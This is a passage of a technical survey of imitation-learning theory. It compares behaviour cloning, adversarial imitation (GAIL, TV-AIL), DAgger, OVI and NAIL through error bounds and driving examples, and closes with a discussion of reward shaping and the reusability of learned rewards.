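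Because MIMIC-MD has a finite list of states and known dynamics, it can compute the mismatch in visited states directly, without training a discriminator. Its advantage over BC comes from knowing the consequences of actions, which an AIL learner discovers by interacting with the environment.

### Linear growth, and what ε measures

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* compares GAIL with BC in endless episodes, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. If the average KL divergence between the expert's and the clone's actions is at most ε, BC's gap is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the divergence between the expert's and GAIL's occupancy measures is at most ε, GAIL's gap is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving from γ =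 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10.

The bound is linear because expected reward depends on occupancy, the share of time the learner spends on each state-action pair. If the learner spends 1% of its time on the wrong pairs, it can lose at most about 1% of the available reward, so the loss grows at most linearly with the horizon. A 1% difference in actions does not guarantee this limit.

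GAIL's linear bound does not by itself show that it makes fewer errors than BC over long tasks, because ε measures action error for BC and the mismatch in visited state-action pairs for GAIL. The clone that errs once in 10,000 steps and never recovers has an action error of 0.0001, but it spends 4.8% of its time on pairs the expert never visits. Multiplying 4.8% by 1,000 steps gives the same 48-point loss as before. To reduce that share to 0.0001, a policy could lose only 0.1 points per episode, which on this task means erring about once in five million steps. The linear bound is an advantage only if adversarial training can reduce the mismatch that far. The paper likewise states that its result does not show that GAIL is better than BC overall.

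These bounds hold at the *population level*, meaning that they take ε as given, as though the learner could compare itself with unlimited demonstrations. The same paper also gives a finite-sample result for GAIL, which adds an error term that falls with the square root of the number of logged pairs and rises with the complexity of the discriminator. A simple discriminator therefore generalises better from a small log, but it may miss differences that matter for the reward.

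*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to whole families of algorithms. A *moment* is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as its average speed. As in the apprenticeship learning game, a discriminator picks the function whose average differs most between the learner and the expert. Here ε is the largest average difference per step that the discriminator can still find, relative to the size of the functions it may use.

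Families of imitation methods differ in the functions they compare and in the states where they compare them. The functions could be the reward for a single step in some families, or Q, the total reward from an action onwards, in others.

| Functions compared | States used | Expert queries | Examples | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | The learner's and the expert's | No | GAIL | εH |
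| Possible Q-values | The expert's | No | BC | εH² |
| Possible Q-values | The learner's | Yes | DAgger | εuH |

The constant u in the last row measures *recoverability*: roughly, how many steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. If the expert can always recover in one step, DAgger's bound is linear in H. If a mistake is permanent, u is about H and the bound is quadratic again. (Swamy and colleagues write T for the horizon and H for this constant.)

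A problem called Cliff shows where BC's extra factor comes from. One wrong action sends the learner over a cliff, and it stays at the bottom for the rest of the episode. Let the allowed average difference ε be 0.0001 and the episode length H be 1,000 steps. Suppose the learner jumps with probability 0.1 on the first step and behaves perfectly otherwise. If the discriminator compares learner and expert only on the expert's states, they differ by 0.1 on one step out of a thousand, an average of 0.0001. The learner is within the limit but loses about 100 points per episode. If the discriminator also uses the learner's own episodes, the two differ on every step spent at the bottom. To keep the average at 0.0001, the learner can then jump with probability of only about 0.0001, so it loses about 0.1 points per episode.

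Swamy and colleagues also show a limit to this result. When mistakes are permanent, an action error of κ in a single state can still reduce performance by an amount on the order of κH², whatever method produced the error. Keeping the mismatch in visits constant as tasks get longer therefore requires mistakes to become rarer, as in the one-in-five-million calculation above.

The optimisation is also harder. In a tree where each action leads to a new branch, a learner that matches rewards has to search over complete paths, while BC only has to choose one action at each of the expert's states. With two actions and twenty steps, there are 1,048,576 paths, but BC has only 40 options to consider, two at each step. The bounds cover only the loss after the search has succeeded and leave out how much practice the search takes.

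### How one demonstration can be enough

None of the results so far explains why GAIL can come close to expert performance on simulated walking tasks with very few demonstrations, sometimes only one. When there are fewer demonstrations than states ($N < S$), the bound $H\sqrt{S/N}$ is larger than $H$, so it doesn't rule out even the worst possible performance.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, looked for the property of these tasks that makes them easy for AIL. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards, and the episode effectively ends if it falls. They turned this into a class of problems with *reachable bad absorbing states*:

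- The states divide into good ones and bad ones.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns one point and can lead to any good state.
- Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state.
- A bad state has no reward and leads only to other bad states.

The offline lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues uses problems from this very class, so these are the hardest problems for BC. Xu and colleagues studied a version of AIL that minimises the total variation distance, which is the sum of absolute differences between the learner's visits and the log's, added up over all steps. They call it TV-AIL. On every problem in the class, its expected gap is at most a constant times

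$$\min\left\{1,\; \sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}\right\},$$

with no H at all.

Their smallest example, put in driving terms, shows the mechanism. The road is wet or dry with equal probability, independently at each of two steps. On either surface, the expert's action keeps the car on the road and the other action puts it in a ditch permanently. Both of the two demonstrations begin on a dry road. At the second step, one is on a dry road and the other is on a wet one. The demonstrations therefore don't include the right action for a wet road *at the first step*.

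BC has to guess there. The car starts on a wet road half the time and the guess is wrong half the time, so the car lands in the ditch with probability 0.25. A car in the ditch loses both points, so the expected loss is 0.5.

For TV-AIL, let β be the probability of taking the expert's action on a wet road at the first step, and assume it copies the expert elsewhere. The mismatch at the first step is 1 whatever β is: every demonstration starts on a dry road, the learner starts on one only half the time, and no action can change that. At the second step, the log is half dry and half wet. The learner is on each surface with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in the ditch with probability 0.5(1 − β), which gives a mismatch of

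$$2\,\big|0.25(1+\beta) - 0.5\big| + 0.5(1-\beta) = 1 - \beta.$$

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1. TV-AIL therefore takes the expert's action in a state that no demonstration covers at that step. It can rule out the other action because it leads to the ditch, which no demonstration ever visits.

(A clone that used the same rule at both steps could simply have copied the action for a wet road from the second step. The example depends on treating the steps separately, as the whole theory does. In a problem where the missing state never appears anywhere in the log, that shortcut would not exist.)

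The general proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step before the last, the expert's action is among the best choices for matching that step's visits, and it is the only best choice for matching the visits at later steps, because any other action raises the chance of being in a bad state. So TV-AIL recovers the expert's action in every good state at the first H − 1 steps. The learner may choose the wrong action at the last step, because there are no later visits to match, but this loses at most one point, which gives the 1 in the bound.

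Xu and colleagues checked this on a problem with 19 good states, one bad state and a single demonstration. At a horizon of 1,000, BC lost 998.87 points and TV-AIL lost 0.71. When they varied the horizon from 100 to 2,000, TV-AIL's loss stayed between 0.69 and 0.71.

In that test, the log gave a very poor estimate of how often the expert visits each state, because one demonstration shows only one of the 19 good states at each step. At H = 1,000, the estimate's total error was 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. Older proofs bound the imitation gap by this error, so they couldn't explain the result. The learner only needs enough information to tell good states from bad ones, not how often the expert visits each good state.

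The pattern was similar on Hopper itself with one demonstration. BC was slightly ahead at 100 steps, with a gap of about 3 compared with 16 for TV-AIL. At 2,000 steps, BC's gap was about 6,200 and TV-AIL's was indistinguishable from zero given the noise.

### Where the horizon comes back

The advantage disappears when actions don't affect later states. Xu and colleagues built a second class of problems in which every state leads only back to itself, and only the expert's action earns a reward. An example is a car trip on which the road is either wet or dry throughout, and the driver's choices affect the passengers' comfort but not where the car goes. A bad action doesn't lead to a state the expert never visits, so later states contain no information about earlier actions.

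Matching visits can then be worse than copying. Suppose wet and dry trips are equally likely, but 4 of the 10 demonstrations happen to be wet. A policy that always takes the expert's action has a mismatch of 0.2 at each step, because it is on a wet road 50% of the time instead of 40%. A policy that takes the expert's action on wet roads only 80% of the time does so in 40% of all steps, which matches the demonstrations, but it spends another 10% on an action they never contain. Its mismatch is also 0.2. TV-AIL can't distinguish the two policies, although the second loses 0.1 points per step. BC would copy the right action on both surfaces and lose nothing.

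If TV-AIL picks at random among such ties, its expected gap on the worst problems of this class is of order $\min\{H, H\sqrt{S/N}\}$, which again grows linearly with H. Xu and colleagues think problems this disconnected are rare in practice, which seems right for a whole task. But many tasks contain some decisions that matter for the reward and barely affect which states are visited later, and matching those visits gives AIL no extra help with such decisions.

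### From the assumptions to practice

| Result | States | Expert | Demonstrations | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, Ross and Bagnell | Any | Deterministic | Not counted; ε is given | Has error rate ε |
| BC, Rajaraman and colleagues | Finite list | Deterministic; a random expert adds a factor of log N | N | Copies every logged action |
| MIMIC-MD, Rajaraman and colleagues | Finite list | Deterministic | N | Knows the dynamics; optimisation error adds to the gap |
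| GAIL, *Error Bounds* | Finite list | Any | Unlimited for the linear bound | Reaches divergence ε |
| Moment matching, Swamy and colleagues | Any | Within the learner's policy class | Unlimited | Nearly solves the game |
| TV-AIL, Xu and colleagues | Finite list, good and bad | Deterministic | One or more | Knows the dynamics; finds the best match |

Exact optimisation is the least realistic of these assumptions, since real AIL training takes gradient steps and stops short of the optimum. Xu and colleagues partly relax it by allowing the learner's mismatch to be within δ of the best possible. The bound then grows by 8δ/c, where c is the smallest probability of getting from one good state to another at a later step under the learner's own policy. In their 20-state problem, δ/c stayed near 0.43 for horizons from 100 to 2,000, so the extra term did not grow with the horizon. But a policy that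 often leaves the good states has a very small c, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The guarantee is meaningful only if the policy is already nearly right, and the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

The result also requires a finite list of states, which is a serious restriction. With camera images, it depends on which images the discriminator's network scores alike, and Xu and colleagues leave this case open. If the network gives a ditch and a road similar scores, the argument for one demonstration fails.

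For the lane-keeping car, these proofs show an advantage for matching visited states when the log is small, mistakes are hard to undo, and a bad outcome looks clearly different from anything in the demonstrations. If the car returns to the centre by itself after a small error, BC's loss is already close to Hε, and AIL can improve on it only slightly. In the proofs, most of the benefit comes from knowing where actions lead. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to find this out by practising, which includes driving into the ditch often enough to learn that the expert never does. Such practice is acceptable in a good simulator but usually not on a road.

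## Proofs of when cloning is enough and when interaction still helps

The proof that BC's loss can grow with the square of the horizon allows the expert to follow an unrelated rule at every step. A neural network that steers a car uses the same parameters throughout, so what it learns from an image in the first minute also applies in the fourth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with shared parameters, BC's loss grows at most linearly with the horizon, provided that the network can represent the expert. They also proved that querying the expert during training can't improve on this in the worst case.

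### Counting mistakes by the episode

Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, such as every possible setting of a network's parameters, and let |Π| be their number. *Realizability* means that Π contains the expert's policy. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, and the learner has N complete demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, BC achieves

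$$\text{imitation gap} \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear in this bound, except through R and |Π|. A simplified version of the argument, for a set of deterministic policies, goes as follows:

1. Let p be the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert *at least once* in an episode.
2. This chance is the same whichever of the two is driving. Until the first disagreement they choose the same actions, so they reach the same states.
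3. Episodes without a disagreement earn the same reward, and the others lose at most R. The gap is therefore at most Rp.
4. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction p of episodes matches all N demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. The chance that any such policy in Π survives is at most $|\Pi| e^{-pN}$. Setting this equal to δ gives $p = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$.

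Older proofs bounded the average error per step by about log|Π|/N, then multiplied by the episode length H to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the episode. Either inequality can be tight on its own, but they can't both be tight for the same policy if that policy fits all the demonstrations.

For example, a clone might make all its mistakes on icy trips and be wrong at every step of them. Its error rate per step then equals its error rate per episode, and multiplying by H counts each of those trips H times. Its mistakes might instead be isolated, like those of the clone that errs once in 10,000 steps. That clone disagrees with the expert in 9.5% of its 1,000-step episodes, so its chance of matching the expert throughout 100 demonstrations is about 1 in 22,000.

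Real networks output probabilities and rarely fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the full proof uses the log loss, the standard BC objective. Minimising this loss estimates the expert's probability of producing each whole episode. The proof measures the remaining error by the *squared Hellinger distance*, $\sum (\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q})^2$, where P and Q are an episode's probabilities under the expert and the clone, and the sum is over all possible episodes.

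Imperfect training also does less harm with the log loss. If training stops with an excess error of ε in the share of wrong actions, the lost reward can be as large as RHε, whereas an excess log loss of ε adds only order Rε to the lost reward. But the log loss is summed over the whole episode, so a policy that gives probability 0.999 to each of the expert's actions has a log loss of 1.0 over 1,000 steps and 2.0 over 2,000. If precision per step stays the same as tasks get longer, ε grows in proportion to the horizon H, and so does the bound on the extra lost reward.

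### Four cases

The growth with H depends on the reward and on how the policy treats different steps. With *dense* rewards, each step can earn up to one point, so R = H. With *sparse* rewards, the total has a fixed limit, such as one point for arriving. Foster and colleagues obtain the following bounds, ignoring constants, where $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at step h:

| | Parameters shared across steps | A separate rule at each step |
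|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R log\|Π\| / N | HR log(max \|Π_h\|) / N |
| Dense rewards | H log\|Π\| / N | H² log(max \|Π_h\|) / N |

The bottom right cell is the familiar quadratic case. A policy with a separate rule at each step requires learning H times as much, and each demonstration gives only one example for each step.

In a problem with 100 states, two actions and dense rewards, a learner that uses one rule for all steps chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ policies, so log|Π| is about 69. Ignoring constants, BC then needs about 7,000 demonstrations to guarantee a gap below 1% of the maximum reward, whatever the horizon. With a separate rule for each of 1,000 steps, it needs about 7 million. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues still holds, but it applies to the right-hand column.

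This also changes how to interpret the test with 19 good states, in which BC lost almost every point and TV-AIL lost almost none. A single 1,000-step demonstration would probably visit nearly all of those states, so a clone that used one rule for every step could have copied most of the expert's actions from it.

The bound is less useful for a real network trained on one demonstration. The network in Foster and colleagues' walking experiment has about 5,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, counting every possible setting of the parameters gives a log|Π| of about 111,000, so the bound is meaningless until there are several hundred thousand demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity give smaller numbers, but with very few demonstrations the theorem still allows AIL to do better than BC, so it doesn't conflict with BC's poor results on Hopper from a single demonstration.

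### What queries and unlimited practice can add

When Foster and colleagues compare offline with "online" imitation, their online learner can query the expert, as in DAgger, whereas an AIL learner can't.

Queries help in the right-hand column of the table, where DAgger's bound stays linear in H if mistakes are easy to correct. With shared parameters, its bound is no better than BC's unless each mistake loses much less than one point. Foster and colleagues consider the shared-parameter case more relevant because nearly all practical imitation learners share parameters across steps.

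They also prove a lower bound. In one problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every algorithm loses on the order of H/N points, even though the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of one point. The bound holds even if the learner knows the dynamics. It therefore also covers a learner with unlimited environment interaction, because interaction without rewards or expert labels can't reveal more than the dynamics.

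A driving example that fits this description shows why. Each trip has a 1/N chance of being icy throughout and is otherwise dry. The two candidate experts drive identically on dry roads and differently on ice. About 37% of the time, none of the N demonstrations includes ice. The learner then has to guess which expert it is copying, and if it guesses wrong it loses H points on every icy trip. Its expected loss per trip is about 0.18H/N. No amount of practice on ice helps, because no demonstration shows what the expert does there. N practice trips on which the learner could query the expert would miss the ice just as often as the demonstrations.

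This lower bound applies to the worst-case problem, and interaction can still help on others. Foster and colleagues expect interaction without expert queries to improve on offline learning in some situations but not all. The TV-AIL proof covers one such situation, where mistakes lead to recognisably bad states.

### Experts that act at random

The step-by-step argument above fails for an expert that acts at random, because such an expert would disagree with a copy of itself. For this case, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

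$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|}{N}} + \frac{R \log N \log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. At each step, the expected total reward after the expert's chosen action can differ from its average over the actions the expert might have chosen. σ² is the sum of the squares of these differences over an episode, averaged over episodes.

A driver who passes an obstacle on the left or the right at random, with equal results, has σ² = 0. The first term vanishes, and the bound is nearly the same as for a deterministic expert. If the choices matter a lot, σ can be as large as H under dense rewards. Keeping the gap to the expert within 1% of the maximum reward then takes about 10,000 log|Π| demonstrations, ignoring constants, compared with 100 log|Π| when σ² = 0. If the allowed gap is a fixed number of reward points, the number of demonstrations needed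 grows with H², even with shared parameters. It grows linearly with H if no single choice changes the later reward by more than a fixed amount.

Querying the expert doesn't remove this worst case either. Knowing the dynamics wouldn't remove it, because the theorem fixes the environment before any algorithm is chosen.

### Checks in simulation

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking task, and on Beamrider, an Atari game. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so the expert scored about 1 at every horizon. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed realizability, and the expert always took its average or most likely action.

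For a given number of demonstrations, the loss on Walker2d hardly changed as the horizon grew. On Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. Because the rewards were scaled, a flat curve means that the loss in unscaled points grows linearly with the horizon.

On two other tasks the loss did rise with the horizon, slightly in a lane-changing game with obstacles and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, which gets harder as the sequence gets longer. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater complexity of the expert, and they support this with a measure based on the size of its network weights. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the result depends heavily on keeping log|Π| fixed. Many long tasks are long because there is more to do, so the complexity of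 the expert would often grow with H.

The experiments are also relevant to the warning that low validation loss doesn't guarantee good driving. On Walker2d with 500 steps and 500 demonstrations, validation loss predicted reward well when the clone trained on log loss. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards.

### Continuous actions

The episode-level argument requires the clone to choose exactly the expert's action at every step of most episodes. This is possible when the action is a button on a game controller. If the action is a steering angle, the clone might choose 3.01 degrees where the expert chose 3.00, so it disagrees in almost every episode and p is close to 1.

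Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that this can make errors grow exponentially, even in systems that look easy to control. They assume the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the system is *exponentially stable*, meaning the effect of a small push fades exponentially quickly, with or without the expert's control. The learner has only demonstrations and doesn't know the dynamics.

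They then construct a family of such problems in which any smooth, deterministic clone, when used, has an error at least $e^{cH}$ times the smallest error achievable on the expert's own states, for some constant c > 0. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help. The result applies to BC, offline reinforcement learning, and IRL without further practice.

The proof uses two pairs of a system and an expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which pair is real. Applying no control would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates well on the demonstrations therefore makes at least one of the systems unstable. If deviations then grow by 10% per step, an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

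In a simulation of the hard case, a clone trained on squared error drifted badly. A policy that did nothing made larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, and it eventually outperformed every learned policy.

There are several ways around the result. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain BC avoids severe compounding if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which Pomerleau's shifted images also achieved. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the compounding in this particular construction, as can a learner that knows the dynamics, although it may need a lot of computation. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever form its policy takes.

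The Walker2d result also involves continuous actions, but it doesn't contradict this, because it covers one task with a smooth learner and the lower bound applies to specially constructed systems. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner can't get close to a deterministic expert in Hellinger distance when actions are continuous, so the flat curves probably have more to do with Walker2d tolerating errors than with the log-loss theorem.

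### An expert that the learner can't represent

Realizability is doubtful when the learner's network is smaller than the expert's or the expert has information that the learner lacks. If the best policy in Π still chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of steps, a learner that minimises the number of wrong actions can lose RHε, and Foster and colleagues note that this is tight in general. Log loss removes the factor H, but only under a stricter measure of how well Π can approximate the expert's whole episodes.

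Expert queries can help here for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, while a simple rule at the second step corrects any mistake. An offline learner has to learn the complicated rule, because the demonstrations contain no corrections. DAgger can ignore that rule and learn the correction from a few queries.

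*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. It cites 2025 work by Nicolas Espinosa-Dice and colleagues and by Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues for the view that BC often stalls because the learner can't represent the expert's policy. But the learner may be able to represent the expert's Q-values, which give the value of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose a commuter chooses between two equally fast roads according to the music on the radio. Predicting her choice requires a model of her taste in music, but the Q-values of the two roads are equal.

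Their algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h, many times, and query the expert in each state it reaches.
2. Find the candidate Q-function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's.
3. Increase the learner's probability of actions to which this function gives a high value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, average the resulting policies, and continue with step h + 1.

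Step 2 has the same purpose as GAIL's discriminator, but it compares Q-values rather than rewards, and it requires querying the expert in states the learner visits.

OVI's guarantee depends on the number of candidate Q-functions and not on the complexity of the expert's policy. However, it requires on the order of $H^5 Q_{\max}^4/\varepsilon^4$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and ε is the acceptable gap. For H = 1,000 steps and a gap of 1% of the maximum, that comes to 10²³ queries. A variant reduces this to about 10¹³. The theorem shows what is possible without representing the policy, and is not an estimate of what a practical system would need.

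Viano and colleagues also prove that offline learning can't achieve the same thing. In a family of two-step problems with only two candidate Q-functions, every offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Methods that derive the policy directly from the Q-values can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. If two actions have equal value, such a policy randomises between them, although the expert always takes the same one. The other action leads to a state that never appears in the demonstrations, where the learner may do badly.

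Another theorem is closer to GAIL, whose discriminator compares rewards. It covers a different family of two-step problems, in which the learner knows the true reward and may both practise and query the expert. The learner still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. It is like a driver who knows which towns are pleasant but not which road from each of 1,000 villages leads to one. At every village, she must either ask a local or try a road. Practice can therefore replace the expert's answers, but only if the learner explores the environment at length. A discriminator that can represent the true reward doesn't remove the need for these rounds.

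The experiment in the same paper used four standard control tasks from the Gymnasium collection. The expert network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64 units each. The offline methods had 10 demonstrations, and the interactive ones had 10 rounds of queries. Viano and colleagues repeated each test 50 times.

At full width, BC and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, whereas OVI still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method based on Q-values, generally declined faster than OVI. This supports the claim that queries and value estimates work best together. But the experiment used a version of OVI with a single rule for all steps, which the proof doesn't cover. It also included no learner that practised without queries, so it can't show whether GAIL would have matched OVI.

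### An expert that makes mistakes

In all the results so far, the goal is to match the expert that the learner observes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the goal is instead to match a clean policy that is better than the observed expert. At each step, the observed expert follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η and makes a random error with probability η.

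Offline learning then becomes exponentially harder with the horizon. For a deterministic clean expert, BC adjusted for known noise needs on the order of

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)^{H+2}}$$

demonstrations to bring the squared Hellinger distance between its episodes and the clean expert's down to ε. They show that this exponential growth is unavoidable for offline methods in the worst case. With an error rate of 1%, the noise multiplies the requirement by about 3 at 100 steps and by about 24,000 at 1,000 steps.

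If the expert errs at random on 1% of steps and one error ruins the rest of the episode, only about one demonstration in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without an error. The log therefore contains almost no examples of how to act late in an error-free episode. A learner that runs its own policy doesn't have to make the expert's random errors, so it can reach those late states and query the expert there, and the answer will be right 99% of the time.

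Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL. In each round, it runs a mixture of candidate policies, queries the noisy expert in every state, and gives more weight to the candidates that best explain the answers. The number of rounds grows no faster than H²/ε². For an error rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, this guarantee is weaker than the offline one. It becomes stronger only at longer horizons or higher error rates. A second version, for a deterministic clean expert, has a guarantee with no horizon factor. It works without an exact model of the noise, as long as errors aren't too frequent and don't concentrate on one wrong action.

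In one experiment, small language models had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate result. The expert made an error with probability 0.2 at each token, and after its first error everything it wrote was random. The NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. BC learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student also gets the expert's feedback on text it has generated itself, learned nothing either. The main difference between NAIL and distillation was that NAIL always generated the student's most probable token instead of sampling, so the student introduced fewer errors of its own. This suggests that querying the expert helps only if the learner's own attempts reach the right states.

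### Practice, queries and the discriminator

The theorems differ in the extra information that they allow the learner:

| Problem for BC | Worst case with demonstrations alone | What helps in the proof | Function that separates learner from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rule at each step | Grows with H² | Known dynamics, or queries if mistakes are recoverable | Not required |
| Few demonstrations, recognisable bad states (Xu and colleagues) | Loses most of the reward | Known dynamics | Visits matched directly |
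| Continuous actions (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Exponential in H for smooth, simple policies | Known dynamics, spread-out data or other forms of policy | Not required |
| Policy too complex, Q-values simple (Viano and colleagues) | Grows with the number of states | Queries in the learner's states | Yes, over Q-values |
| Noisy expert (Sriraman and colleagues) | Exponential in H | Queries in the learner's states | Not required |

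The top three rows give only indirect evidence that interacting with the environment without an expert helps, because the proofs assume the dynamics are known. The village example shows that learning the dynamics through practice can take a lot of interaction.

The bottom two rows depend on the expert's answers, and in these proofs practice alone can't replace them. If the demonstrations contain mistakes, GAIL's discriminator learns to treat those mistakes as expert behaviour, and a policy that matches the log perfectly will reproduce them. When the log is noisy, the proofs therefore favour having an expert label the states the learner visits over training a discriminator.

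## The reward each method produces and whether it can be reused

The proofs so far are about the quality of the policy a method produces. But a policy learned for one car on one kind of road may fail when the tyres or the weather change. A reward for good driving could be used to train a new policy for the new conditions, and a person could check the reward first. A reward can also be more compact than a policy. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting which way drivers turn in a road network. With 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each, a table of turns for every possible destination needs four million entries. A reward needs 4,000, one for each road, and a planner can compute the turns from it.

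### Many rewards explain the same driving

Maximum causal entropy IRL rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, but many others still fit the same demonstrations equally well. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same under the change

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the *potential* Φ can be any function of the state. The result is a *shaping reward*. Over an episode, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. (In a finite episode, this requires a potential of zero after the last decision.) Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*,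 prove that the difference in value between any two policies is also the same under both rewards. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't show which of these rewards the expert had in mind.

This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. In the three-state lane example, suppose the true reward is one point for each decision made in the centre, the potential is 5 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting. The shaped reward, stored by state and action, is then 1 for "hold" in the centre, −4 for "drift" from the centre, 5 for "correct" at the edge and 0 for "hold" at the edge. Leaving the centre loses five points and returning regains them, so the best policy is still to stay there.

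Now suppose the edge ices over, so that "correct" spins the wheels without moving the car. The stored reward for "correct" is still 5. Over ten decisions, holding in the centre earns 10, but drifting once and then trying to correct nine times earns 41. A policy trained on this reward learns to leave the lane, which earns only 1 point under the true reward.

The mistake comes from attaching the change in potential to the action instead of to the state the action leads to. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses the same kind of state-action reward to explain why IRL can fail when the dynamics change.

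### The reward inside a clone

BC produces no explicit reward, but under one assumption about the expert its log-probabilities are a shaping reward. The assumption is that the expert is *soft-optimal*, which means that it picks actions at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Here Q(s,a) is the soft Q-value, the expected reward from that action onwards plus a bonus for later randomness. The soft value of a state is $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Without discounting, the derivation takes three lines:

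$$
\begin{aligned}
\log \pi_E(a \mid s) &= Q(s,a) - V(s), \\
Q(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \\
\log \pi_E(a \mid s) &= r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the true reward with V as the potential. Since BC estimates the left-hand side, a trained clone gives an estimate of a shaping reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues use this estimate to give adversarial training a better starting point. They argue that compounding error hardly affects this use of the clone, because errors compound when the clone chooses the actions, whereas each reward is computed from a single state-action pair.

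That argument works only near the states in the log. At the edge of the lane, the clone from the earlier example has log-probabilities of −0.11 for "hold", −2.30 for "drift" and minus infinity for "correct", so it never takes the one action that would bring the car back. The guarantee that Xu, Chen and colleagues prove includes a factor for this problem, equal to the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's visits to the expert's. They leave the remaining errors for later practice to correct.

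The clone's log-probability is also of little use as a reward in a new environment. At the last step, the soft Q-value under this reward is log π(a|s), so the soft value is log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0. The same calculation gives zero at every earlier step, wherever the actions lead. The soft-optimal policy is therefore the clone in *every* environment, and retraining with an entropy bonus on an icy road returns the policy the engineers already had. Without the bonus, reinforcement learning favours states in which the clone is confident, which may not be safe.

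### GAIL's discriminator after training

If the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 on every state-action pair they visit, so each of the three usual reward formulas gives all those pairs the same reward. For this reason, Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. On pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the formula for the best discriminator is zero divided by zero, so the output depends on how the network generalises and on what remains from earlier training rounds.

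While training continues, mistakes in those places tend to correct themselves. Suppose D is wrongly 0.7 on the verge. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 1.20 there, compared with 0.69 in the centre, so the policy starts moving towards the verge. But the next batch of driving contains verge pairs labelled as the learner's, and training on them pushes D down. If the engineers freeze the discriminator and train a new policy, this correction stops. The new policy drives randomly at first, reaches the verge early, and can collect 1.20 per decision by staying there.

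Classical IRL is less exposed to this problem because it trains a policy to completion against each candidate reward. GAIL needs less interaction with the environment because it takes only a few policy steps per round, but this means no policy has to learn from the final reward alone. Sapora and colleagues saw the effect on simulated control tasks, where rewards from modern adversarial methods consistently failed to train strong policies from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from.

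Their remedy is to combine several reward networks, use a more stable loss and occasionally reset the policy to random behaviour during training. The resets probably help because they keep giving the discriminator examples of an untrained policy's mistakes.

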